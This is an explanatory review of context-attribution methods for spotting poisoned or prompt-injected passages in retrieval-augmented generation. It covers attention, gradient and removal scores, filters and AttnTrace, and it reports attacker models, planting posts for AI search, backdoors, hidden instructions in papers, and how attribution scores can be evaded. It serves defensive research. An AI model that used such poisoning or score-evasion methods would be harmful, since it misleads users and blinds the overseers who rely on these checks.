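# Can attribution tools identify the passage behind an AI answer when attackers try to hide it?

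## How a model answers from retrieved passages, and what an attribution score claims

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system first fetches relevant passages from a document collection or the web, and a language model then writes its answer from them. Facebook's AI research team introduced the method in 2020. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it was meant to make up for two faults of language models, which know only what was in their training data and tend to produce plausible falsehoods when asked about recent or specialised topics. AI search engines and many software agents now work this way.

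The method gives anyone who can get a passage into the collection a chance to influence the answer. Context attribution is one proposed safeguard. It scores each part of the text given to the model by how much it contributed to a particular answer. An overseer can use the scores to filter passages, raise an alarm, block an action or trace a bad answer to its cause. All of these uses assume that the scores still identify the right passage when its writer tries to hide its influence.

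### From a question to an answer

The work starts before anyone asks a question. The operator cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and keeps the $k$ passages whose vectors lie closest. A second model often re-ranks the candidates more carefully. Software then joins an instruction, the surviving passages and the question into one text, the context, and the language model writes its answer from that. In notation close to that of Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, the whole pipeline is

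$$y = F(Q,\; R(Q, D),\; P),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $D$ the document collection, $R$ the retriever, $P$ the instruction, $F$ the language model and $y$ the answer.

Mu and colleagues explain that a planted text must therefore meet two conditions. It must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to pick it. Once in the context, it must be misleading enough to override what the model learned in training and produce the attacker's intended answer.

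I use one invented example from here on. Someone asks what year the Ellerby Bridge opened, and the system retrieves ten passages. Nine are genuine. Four of these give the correct year, 1934, and the other five cover topics such as the tolls, the engineer and a repainting. The tenth is a poisoned passage, which an attacker planted to change the answer. It states, in the same encyclopaedic tone as the others, that the bridge opened in 1961. (If it instead contained an instruction to answer "1961", it would be a prompt injection.) The model answers "1961". This ratio is realistic, as *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that one altered passage among ten can be enough to manipulate the answers of existing systems.

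### Tokens, heads and attention weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. Most of the information that moves between tokens passes through attention heads, small units that work in parallel within each layer. A head lets the token the model is processing take in information from the tokens before it, and the attention weight is the share of that information that comes from one particular token.

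The head computes the weights as follows. The current token has a query vector $q$, and each of the $n$ tokens it can draw on has a key vector $h_i$, all of length $d$. In the notation of Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, the weight on token $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\beta_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta_i}}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\langle q, h_i\rangle}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The inner product $\langle q, h_i\rangle$ is large when a key matches the query. The exponential stretches the differences, and the denominator makes the weights add up to one, an operation called the softmax. Suppose there are only three tokens: "1961" in the planted passage with $\beta = 3$, and "1934" and "tolls" in genuine passages with $\beta = 1$ each. Then "1961" gets a weight of about 0.79, and the other two get a little under 0.11 each. Because the total is fixed, one token's weight can rise only if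 the weight on others falls.

The weight determines how much a head takes from a token, but the content comes from a third vector, the value vector, which is not in the formula. So a head can put a large weight on a token and still pass on little that matters to the answer.

### Three families of score

**Attention scores** add up these weights. The simplest version averages the weight on each passage token across all answer tokens, heads and layers, then combines the results into one number per passage. Wang and colleagues describe a baseline that averages over the passage's tokens, whereas Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use a sum in *ContextCite*. A sum favours long passages, while an average can give a low score to a long passage in which only one token matters. Wang and colleagues also observed that the weight within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often full stops,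 which makes the rest of the signal noisy. For the bridge question, an attention score would most likely rank the planted passage first, because the model drew on that passage's "1961" when it wrote "1961" in the answer. The four passages with "1934" would probably come next, with the one about repainting near the bottom.

**Gradient attribution** measures how fast the probability of the answer changes when the vector of an input token changes very slightly. The version in Cohen-Wang and colleagues takes the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the vectors of a passage's tokens and adds up the absolute values. In the bridge case, the token "1961" in the planted passage should score high. But absolute values don't show whether a change raises or lowers the answer's probability, so a genuine passage that pushes the model strongly towards 1934 can also score high. The gradient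 also describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while edits to a document make larger changes.

**Removal scores** take a passage out and run the model again. The plainest is the leave-one-out score, the fall in the log-probability of the answer when one passage $s_i$ is gone:

$$\text{LOO}(s_i) = \log p(y \mid C, Q) - \log p(y \mid C \setminus s_i, Q),$$

with $C$ here standing for the retrieved passages. Say the model gives "1961" a probability of 0.80 with all ten passages and 0.02 without the planted one. The planted passage then scores $\ln(0.80/0.02) \approx 3.7$. Removing one of the "1934" passages might raise the probability of "1961" from 0.80 to 0.85, for a score of about $-0.06$: that passage was working, weakly, against the answer. The repainting passage would score close to zero. This costs one extra run of the model per passage, and more elaborate members of the family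 remove many different combinations.

Computing attention or gradient scores requires access to the inside of the model, which users of a commercial system do not have. Wang et al. and Choudhary et al. both propose computing the scores on an open stand-in model, such as Llama-3.1-8B. The scores then describe how the stand-in processes the passages and the answer, and they apply to the model that produced the answer only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

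### Reading, changing and being to blame

People use attribution scores to answer at least three different questions, including what the model read and what changed its answer. Attention weights come closest to showing what the model read. What changed the answer is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention such as removing a passage. Choudhary and colleagues base their defence on attention as a "lightweight, empirically motivated proxy" and disclaim any causal reading of it.

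None of the scores in the three families shows who is to blame for an answer. If the bridge question had no attacker and only one passage, a genuine one that gives the opening year, the model would answer "1934" from that passage. The passage would get the most attention, and removing it would ruin the answer, so its scores would look much like those of the planted passage in the original case. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with an agent that a user asks to transfer money to Alice. If the agent has to look up Alice's account number, the tool that returns it must influence the transfer, even though the user chose the recipient, so the tool's influence doesn't show whether the user authorised the transfer.

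The model or the surrounding software produces the citations beside an AI search engine's answer as text, usually to indicate that a page supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this corroborative attribution, and they distinguish it from contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that caused the statement. A cited page can support an answer that it did not influence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, named this pattern post-rationalization and found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the figure at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions and found that training agents to answer correctly did not lower it.

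In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested almost the same situation as the bridge example. They replaced a date throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gives the new date is using the passages, and one that repeats the old date is answering from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory, although the rate depends on how far they moved the date. The four larger models attached citations to these claims about as readily as to any others. Automatic checks of whether a passage supports the claim did no better than chance at separating claims made from memory from those based on the passages. So the citation printed under "1961" is poor evidence of where the model got that date, and attribution scores are meant to provide better evidence.

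### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a score matches the real effect of the input on the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. A score that singled out the best-written passage about the bridge's opening might satisfy every reader and still misidentify the passage that affected the output. They therefore reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation.

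The usual test, erasure, deletes the passages with the highest scores and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare methods with a version of this test called the top-$k$ log-probability drop. Attention scores came close to their own removal-based method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so the faithfulness of attention seems to depend on the model. Because the test measures faithfulness by removing passages, it favors methods that also score by removal. When only one passage is deleted, the leave-one-out score does best by definition.

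Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Because an explanation approximates what the model did, it loses information and must differ from the model's actual behavior on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. This is sensible for ordinary use, where people come across unfaithful explanations only by accident, but an attacker can choose part of the input and search for cases where the explanation is unfaithful. High average faithfulness on benchmark questions is therefore weaker evidence that a method will be faithful under attack than that it will be faithful in ordinary use.

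### Three attackers

The pipeline formula sorts attackers by the part of it they can change.

The first attacker can only plant passages, that is, add them to $D$. Choudhary and colleagues assume this attacker controls at most a fixed fraction of the $k$ retrieved passages, one in ten for the bridge, and cannot modify or delete existing passages. Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary much more. Tran and colleagues describe an insert-only attacker who cannot even read the collection. They also distinguish black-box access to a retriever or model, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box access, where the attacker also has the parameters. Choudhary and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both assume an attacker with full knowledge of the system. This is the right assumption for judging a defence, because how it works seldom stays secret and anyone can download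 an open model as a stand-in. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

Planting text for AI search to cite takes little skill or money. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI-search platforms, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and the Chinese service Doubao. They collected 17,211 citations to learn which sites each platform draws on. They then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms behind frequently cited sites, and found low or medium barriers to both steps on 15 of them. Next they published articles about an invented concept, marked with distinctive made-up phrases and figures. Eight of the ten AI-search platforms cited the articles within seven days. The team had only an ordinary user's access to every platform. In a separate trial, it paid $14 to a marketing service that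 produced 13 public posts on another invented topic, and Doubao cited one of them within the hour.

Once a platform had started to cite the made-up concept, 62.9% of responses cited the planted articles, but only 32.2% repeated a marker in the answer. Perplexity cited the articles in 37.1% of its responses and never repeated a marker, so here too a citation didn't show that the answer had used the article. The planted articles also had no genuine sources to compete with, because nobody else had written about the concept. On an opinion topic with plenty of existing discussion, the citation rate fell to 18.8% and the marker rate to 3.5%, although the topics differed in other ways. The bridge example, with its four genuine passages, is closer to the opinion topic. The experiment establishes that ordinary posts reach the context of commercial systems, but it is less clear how often they beat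 genuine sources once there. Doubao kept citing the articles for at least four days after the team had deleted them, which matters for anyone tracing an answer afterwards.

A second attacker alters passages after retrieval, by tampering with the output of $R$. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, gives the example of a compromised cache between retriever and model. This attacker cannot change the model or the index, or choose which passages are retrieved, but can see which ones were, which an attacker who plants passages has to guess. In the bridge case, the attacker could change 1934 to 1961 in all four genuine passages, leaving no passage that disagrees with the others for a score to detect. Fasolino measured the effect on a compressed Llama 3.1 8B that was told to answer using only three retrieved passages. Of the answers that were right with clean text, 0.4% went wrong when no passage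 was altered, 35.7% with one altered, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The test had only 37 distinct questions, and the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 92%.

The third attacker alters $F$ or $R$ itself. Tran and colleagues describe backdoors that an attacker builds in during training and that a particular trigger in the question or a retrieved passage activates. Someone who trains or fine-tunes a model and then publishes it knows everything about it and need not be present when the question is asked. This attacker poses a different kind of threat to attribution, because attention weights and gradients are computed from parameters that the attacker has set. The attackers in Wang and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues only add text, so the results from those two papers do not cover this attacker.

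### Filtering, tracing and how to count

An overseer can apply the scores at two moments. One is before the user sees an answer, when the system can filter out passages with suspicious scores. Choudhary and colleagues build such a filter using attention. Its scores measure attention from the words of a response back to the passages, so the system must generate a response before it can filter. A filter also runs on every question, before anyone knows whether something is wrong. Most questions are harmless, and dropping a genuine passage may cause the system to lose a correct answer.

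Tracing starts later, once someone knows that the answer is bad because a user complained, a fact-checking system flagged it or a developer found it in testing. The job is to find the passage responsible. A tracer can use slow methods and does not need to decide whether an attack took place, but it cannot help the user who has already read that the bridge opened in 1961.

Both uses share a few measures. When a method names $N$ passages as suspects, precision is the share of those $N$ that an attacker planted, and recall is the share of all planted passages that appear among the $N$. If a tracer lists five suspects for the bridge answer and the planted passage is one of them, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2. In Wang and colleagues' main tests of planted false content, the attacker writes five passages per question and the method names five suspects, so precision and recall are equal whenever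 all five planted passages reach the context. Results from these tests do not carry over directly to attacks with a single planted passage.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Wang and colleagues compute it before and after removing the suspect passages, which shows whether the tracing helped. In their prompt-injection tests, an attack succeeds if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the output, so if the attacker wanted "1961", the output "one source says 1961, but the bridge opened in 1934" would count as a success. Fasolino's rates include refusals, so reading them as attack success rates would overstate the attacker's success. With all three passages altered, the model repeated a planted value in only 15.2% of runs.

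An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to change the model's answer and keep the passage's attribution score low in the same attempt. The attack fails if the answer is still 1934, or if it changes to "1961" but the passage ranks first among the suspects. If a success rate and a recall figure come from separate experiments, they don't show how often an attack does both.

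## The case that a planted passage must draw attention

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the attacker's two aims, changing the answer and keeping the passage's score low, conflict. In the bridge example, four of the ten passages support 1934. If a single planted passage still makes the model answer "1961", it must have influenced the answer more than any other passage. Such uneven influence should leave a trace inside the model, even if the passage looks ordinary to a reader.

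The argument has two steps. The first, that a minority which overturns the majority has outsized influence, is close to a truism as long as the majority really does support another answer. The second is that this influence shows up in the attention weights, which Choudhary and colleagues treat as a proxy and not as a causal measure. They expect the proxy to work because the people who wrote the existing attacks weren't trying to avoid it. (Their own adaptive attacks, which do try, sometimes succeed.)

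One of their examples asks how many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Família in Barcelona are complete. The correct answer was five, but the planted passage said three. When Llama 2 answered "3", individual tokens in the planted passage, such as "3" and "6", drew more attention than many entire genuine passages. Across all successful attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, the most-attended token in a planted passage received 2.6 to 6 times as much attention as the most-attended token in a genuine one, depending on the model and the questions.

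### Stealth as a guessing game

Choudhary and colleagues define stealth through a game. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves $k$ passages from the clean collection. An attacker who knows the whole system then plants passages, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of $k$, and the arbiter retrieves again. The defender receives both sets in random order and has to guess which one the attacker corrupted. The defender's advantage is

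$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr[\text{defender wins}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

which is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 0.5 for someone who is always right. An attack is $\tau$-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power (technically, polynomial time) has an advantage above $\tau$.

Their own defender measures how the answer's attention is spread over the passages and picks the set where it is spread more unevenly. On average it was right for 78% of successful attacks, an advantage of 0.28. The average covers four models, three sets of questions and two attacks, and results for individual settings ranged from 41%, which is worse than guessing, to 99%. The definition of stealth covers every possible defender, so one that is right this often is enough to show that the attacks were not stealthy. An attack that escaped this defender would not necessarily be stealthy, because a better defender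 might still detect it.

### The variance filter on ten passages

A real overseer has no clean set to compare with and must judge one set of passages on its own. For this, Choudhary and colleagues use the normalised passage attention score. Let $A_{uv}$ be the attention weight from answer token $u$ to context token $v$, averaged over all heads and layers. For each passage $z_t$, they add up the weights on the $K$ tokens that get the most attention, then express the result as a percentage of the total for all $k$ passages:

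$$S_K(z_t) = \sum_{u}\;\sum_{v \in \text{Top}_K(z_t)} A_{uv}, \qquad \text{NPAS}(z_t) = 100 \cdot \frac{S_K(z_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} S_K(z_i)}.$$

They try $K = 5$, $K = 10$ and all tokens. With a small fixed $K$, a passage gains little from merely being long. The filter then works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer from all the passages, and the filter computes each passage's share of the attention.
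2. The filter sorts the passages by share and recomputes the shares, because models attend slightly more to text near the end of the context.
3. If the variance of the shares is at or below a threshold, the filter keeps every passage that is left.
4. Otherwise it drops the passage with the largest share and goes back to step 3 with the rest. It stops once it has removed the fraction $\epsilon$ that it assumes an attacker could control.

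Suppose the planted bridge passage gets 28% of the attention and the nine genuine passages get 8% each. The mean is 10%, so the variance is

$$\frac{(28-10)^2 + 9\,(8-10)^2}{10} = \frac{324 + 36}{10} = 36.$$

Choudhary and colleagues measured the variance with Llama 2 on clean sets of passages for news questions, then set the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation, which is 26.2. The variance here is 36, so the filter drops the planted passage and the model answers again from the nine genuine ones. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the filter cannot drop a second passage, whatever the remaining shares are.

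If the other nine passages receive equal shares of attention, a single passage crosses the threshold at a share of about 25%. Variance rises less when the attention is split between several planted passages. Two planted passages with 18% each and eight genuine ones with 8% each give a variance of only 16, so the filter would keep all ten.

### Four assumptions

That last calculation shows why the argument depends on **bounded corruption**, meaning that the attacker controls fewer than half of the retrieved passages, and preferably far fewer. If most of the passages are planted, attention is divided among them, and no method that relies on agreement between passages can recover the truth without outside information.

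Choudhary and colleagues also assume that the genuine passages agree on the correct answer and that at least two of them support it. If only one does, it may attract the most attention, and the filter may then drop it.

The defender also needs **access to attention weights**, from the answering model or an open stand-in. Mistral-7B was the stand-in for GPT-4o, which is closed. Finally, the attack must **target the content of the answer**, with a passage that contains or strongly implies the wrong answer. The high scores come from tokens that match what the model writes, so there is no particular reason to expect them from an attack that changes the style of an answer or extracts private data.

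### How well the filter works

The main tests planted one passage among ten and covered five models and two attacks, one using false content and the other a prompt injection. Counting all tokens in each passage, the average attack success rate across models and attacks fell from 24% to 7.5% on multiple-choice news questions, from 33% to 6.7% on the same kind of questions without options, and from 22% to 7.0% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Choudhary and colleagues report slightly lower averages of 6.6%, 6.0% and 4.8%, which match the results for the best value of $K$ for each model and attack. An overseer would have to fix $K$ in advance, but the difference is small here.

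When the passages came from Wikipedia instead of Google Search, injections against Llama 2 succeeded on 90.2% of multi-step questions without the filter. The filter cut this to 11.4% when it counted the top five tokens, but only to 44.0% when it counted all of them.

On Mistral-7B and Llama 2, the filter removed the planted passage in 86% of the attacks that had succeeded without the filter. Length could explain part of this, because the planted false-content passages were about twice as long as genuine ones, which raises their score when all tokens count. But length can't explain all of it, since injected passages of ordinary length were also easy to find.

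The filter also lowered accuracy on questions that nobody had attacked, by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, and removed at least one passage from 24% of clean sets. Choudhary and colleagues accept this because, they argue, losing one genuine passage rarely changes an answer that several others support.

### When several passages plant the same answer

The variance filter looks for one or a few passages that stand out. Wang and colleagues designed AttnTrace to trace answers after the fact, often when several planted passages push the same answer. They found that attention spreads across such a group, an effect they call attention dispersion.

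It follows from the softmax, in which the weights must add up to one. Take a context of 1,000 tokens and a head that gives one key token a raw score of 6 and every other token a score of 0. The key token gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 999} \approx \frac{403}{1402} \approx 0.29.$$

If ten tokens have a score of 6, each gets an attention weight of $403/(4034 + 990) \approx 0.08$. Each token still matches the query as well as before, but its weight is lower because nine other tokens match equally well.

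Wang and colleagues prove a general bound. Let $m$ be the number of tokens that can induce the answer and $\Delta$ the largest gap between the raw scores of any two of them. The largest weight among them satisfies

$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta \le \lVert q\rVert \sqrt{\frac{2m\,\lambda_{\max}}{d}}.$$

Here $q$ is the query vector, $d$ is its number of dimensions, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the tokens' key vectors, which measures how much those vectors differ. If the tokens are identical, $\Delta = 0$ and no token can have more than $1/m$ of the attention. For ten tokens that limit is 0.1, close to the 0.08 above. As the key vectors differ more, the bound soon becomes too loose to rule anything out. Wang and colleagues tested planted passages that supported the same false answer, holding the length of the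 context constant, and the largest weight did fall steadily as they added more of them.

This is only an upper bound, so it supports just part of the case that a planted passage must draw attention. It explains how planted tokens can each get little attention, but it does not guarantee that they get much. Dispersion also doesn't change how tokens rank within one head. In the example, a key token still has about 403 times the weight of an ordinary one. The harm presumably comes from averaging over many heads, where smaller weights are easier to lose in the noise.

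AttnTrace counters noise by averaging only the five most-attended tokens in each text, which Wang and colleagues call top-$K$ averaging. It counters dispersion by scoring a random 40% of the texts, doing this 30 times, and averaging the results. If five of 50 passages are planted, each draw contains 20 passages, two of them planted on average. In the softmax example, a draw with 400 tokens, four of them key tokens, would raise the weight of each key token from 0.08 to 0.20.

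### AttnTrace against nine other methods

Wang and colleagues compared AttnTrace with gradient attribution, plain averaged attention, leave-one-out scores and six further methods:

- AT2 learns from training data how much each attention head should count.
- Self-citation asks the model to name the texts it used.
- The single-passage score is the probability of the answer when that passage is the only context.
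- Shapley values average a passage's effect over many combinations of the others.
- ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits a simple model to the effects of many random removals.
- TracLLM, an earlier tool from the same group as AttnTrace, combines several removal scores in a search through groups of texts.

For the injection tests, they inserted an instruction five times into documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words and cut the documents into 100-word pieces. Each method flagged five pieces as suspects. All scores come from Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the results for three sets of documents, in the order MuSiQue, NarrativeQA and QMSum, and the last column gives the time per answer.

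| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 / 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.06 | 8.8 / 10.8 / 6.6 |
| Plain attention | 0.77 / 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.64 | 2.1 / 3.3 / 1.9 |
| AT2 | 0.87 / 0.86 / 0.95 | 0.71 / 0.76 / 0.74 | 2.6 / 4.0 / 2.5 |
| Self-citation | 0.22 / 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.17 / 0.22 / 0.16 | 2.2 / 3.4 / 3.0 |
| Single passage | 0.94 / 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.77 | 4.2 / 5.4 / 4.0 |
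| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.18 / 0.15 | 192.1 / 464.4 / 181.5 |
| Shapley | 0.68 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.63 / 0.62 | 455.9 / 1043.2 / 417.9 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.78 / 0.90 | 0.60 / 0.69 / 0.70 | 410.7 / 648.3 / 362.4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.77 / 0.84 / 0.77 | 403.7 / 644.7 / 358.8 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.85 / 0.78 | 21.7 / 44.0 / 19.4 |

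Recall stays below 1 even for near-perfect methods because an inserted instruction can straddle two pieces, which leaves more than five to find. In the tests of false content, with five planted passages per question, the system retrieved 50 passages. Here each cell gives the results for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.11 / 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.33 / 0.13 | 1.7 / 1.6 / 1.1 |
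| Plain attention | 0.87 / 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.7 |
| AT2 | 0.66 / 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.66 / 0.61 | 1.7 / 1.5 / 1.1 |
| Self-citation | 0.74 / 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.7 |
| Single passage | 0.87 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.77 / 0.75 | 1.8 / 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.34 | 32.5 / 27.1 / 18.8 |
| Shapley | 0.82 / 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.75 / 0.72 | 152.2 / 145.5 / 107.7 |
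| ContextCite | 0.83 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 179.5 / 170.2 / 101.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 / 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.80 / 0.79 | 144.2 / 135.3 / 96.4 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.89 | 8.5 / 8.1 / 5.8 |

AttnTrace comes first or ties for first on precision and recall in all six tests, but the size of its lead depends on the attack. For injections, the single-passage score is almost as precise and several times faster. For false content, AttnTrace beats the single-passage score by 9 to 18 points. On a second model, Qwen-2-7B, the single-passage score matches AttnTrace on injections, and self-citation, which does very poorly on Llama, reaches 0.92 on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

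The low leave-one-out figures are easy to misread because these tests count a method as right when it names a planted passage. If five passages all give the answer 1961, removing one leaves four, so the model remains almost as likely to give that answer. Leave-one-out measures this small effect correctly, but someone looking for planted passages wants to know which ones were planted.

The two tables leave out RAGOrigin, a strong competing tool built for retrieval systems. In a separate comparison, RAGOrigin matched AttnTrace on injections and beat it on false content (0.97 to 0.99 precision) in about half the time. But RAGOrigin scores each passage independently, and it did badly when Wang and colleagues split an instruction into parts that only worked together. In that test on MuSiQue, its precision and recall were 0.33 and 0.37, compared with 0.78 and 0.87 for AttnTrace.

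Scores from a stand-in model also worked for closed models. With three copies of an instruction inserted, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer on 60% of MuSiQue questions. When Llama-3.1-8B scored GPT-5's answers, it found 92% of the affected texts, and removing the five texts it flagged reduced the attack success rate to zero.

### A hidden instruction in a paper under review

Wang and colleagues also tried AttnTrace on a real document. The newspaper Nikkei had found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, in white or tiny type, to make AI reviewers praise the papers. Wang and colleagues took one of these papers, which was 18,350 words long, converted it to plain text and asked GPT-4o-mini for a review. The model strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace, with Llama-3.1-8B as the stand-in, then ranked the paper's 100-word segments by their contribution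 to the review. It ranked the segment with the hidden instruction first and took 36.2 seconds.

The instruction affected the tone of a long review, which is harder to trace to its source than a single wrong date. But this is only one paper, and the instruction was blunt enough that a search for commands addressed to a language model would also have found it.

### Attention that leaves the user's instruction

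In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how much attention the last token of the input, just before the model starts to answer, gives to the user's instruction. With ordinary data, certain attention heads attend strongly to that instruction. When the data contains a prompt injection, their attention shifts to the injected instruction. Hung and colleagues call this shift the distraction effect. The kinds of attack that succeeded more often also produced a larger shift.

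To find these heads, the researchers took 30 random sentences and made a second version of each with a crude injection added. They kept a head only if its mean attention to the instruction on the clean versions, minus four standard deviations, exceeded its mean on the attacked versions plus four standard deviations. On Llama-3-8B, about 0.3% of heads passed. The focus score is the average attention to the instruction over these heads, and a low score raises an alarm.

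They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across five models and two benchmarks, AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00. Using all the heads of Llama-3-8B lowered it from 0.986 to 0.821 on one benchmark. This suggests that methods that average over every head, such as the variance filter and AttnTrace, lose useful information.

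The alarm adds almost no computation, because the model computes these weights anyway. But it flags the whole input without identifying a passage. It also has no obvious use against a passage that only states a false opening year, since that passage contains no competing instruction.

Long inputs are also a problem. Hung and colleagues found that data length made little difference. But in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) got near-chance detection for most model families on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools. They attribute this to the tools' long, structured output, although their AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases. Wang and colleagues saw a similar weakness in long documents, where Attention Tracker missed 64% of the simplest injections. When they gave Attention Tracker only the three texts that AttnTrace ranked highest,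 it missed 21%.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, provide the most direct evidence for the argument from influence. They placed 2,000 injections in structured prompts for each of two recent models and separated those the model obeyed from those it didn't. Attention Tracker distinguished obeyed injections from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.887 on Gemma 4 26B. For failed injections, the AUROC was only 0.691 and 0.636. A probe trained to detect whether an injection was present showed the opposite pattern on Qwen, scoring 0.637 for obeyed injections and 0.898 for failed ones. Attention seems to track whether the model obeys an injection more than whether one is present, as the argument predicts. The attackers in this test did not see the detector's scores and were not trying to lower them.

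### A claim of mathematical necessity

Choudhary and colleagues report an empirical regularity. *Spectral Guardrails*, a paper at the same 2026 machine learning conference, makes the stronger claim that a successful injection must disrupt the pattern of attention, and offers a proof.

The proof treats attention as a graph. In the construction that *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) uses to detect faulty tool calls, each token is a node, and the attention weight between two tokens is the strength of their link. Because attention runs in one direction, the method makes the links symmetric before combining the heads of a layer into one graph. It then forms the Laplacian, a matrix with each node's total link strength on the diagonal and the negated link strengths elsewhere. The Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, called the algebraic connectivity, is zero when the graph is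 split into separate pieces and small when only weak links connect the pieces.

A four-token example shows this. Two tokens belong to the system's instructions and two to an injection. The link inside each pair has strength 1, and each token is linked to both tokens in the other pair with strength $w$. For $w$ below 1, the algebraic connectivity is $4w$. Lowering $w$ from 0.25 to 0.01 reduces the connectivity from 1 to 0.04, even though the links inside each pair haven't changed.

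*Spectral Guardrails* claims that a successful injection is mathematically incompatible with a "healthy" attention graph, so it must make the graph's connectivity collapse. The claim applies only to injections that work, and it depends on how "healthy" is defined. A stricter definition makes the theorem easier to prove, but more harmless inputs may also fail to meet it. The claim covers injections in the user's turn that draw a model away from its system instructions. A planted passage that says 1961 and doesn't otherwise interfere with the model's task is a different kind of attack.

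The accompanying detector, a trained probe that combines several graph measures across layers, reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 on seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. On the benchmark where attacks are hardest to detect from wording, it scored 0.965, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies did nearly as well, at 0.951. Good detection on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence for the theorem.

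## The case that an explanation can change while the answer stays the same

The variance filter and AttnTrace both treat a high attention score as a sign of influence. Since 2017, sceptics have argued that attribution scores can change even when the output they should explain doesn't. They found inputs that look the same to a person and get the same prediction from a network, but receive very different scores. An attacker might therefore change a score on purpose while keeping the output the same. The early work used image classifiers and older text models, so it's unclear how much of it applies to planted passages.

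### Fragile saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the network's label. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network labelled correctly and searched for invisible changes that would alter the map but keep the label. In their main examples, no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255.

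The tests covered plain gradients and two refinements. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one, and DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference image back through the layers. In one case the network still labelled a photograph "trailer truck" while the area highlighted in the explanation maps moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

When the researchers added random noise that raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. That measure is strict, because it counts a loss even when a pixel's neighbour takes its place, and the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. Changes found by deliberate search did far more damage. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack, and small images held up better than large ones.

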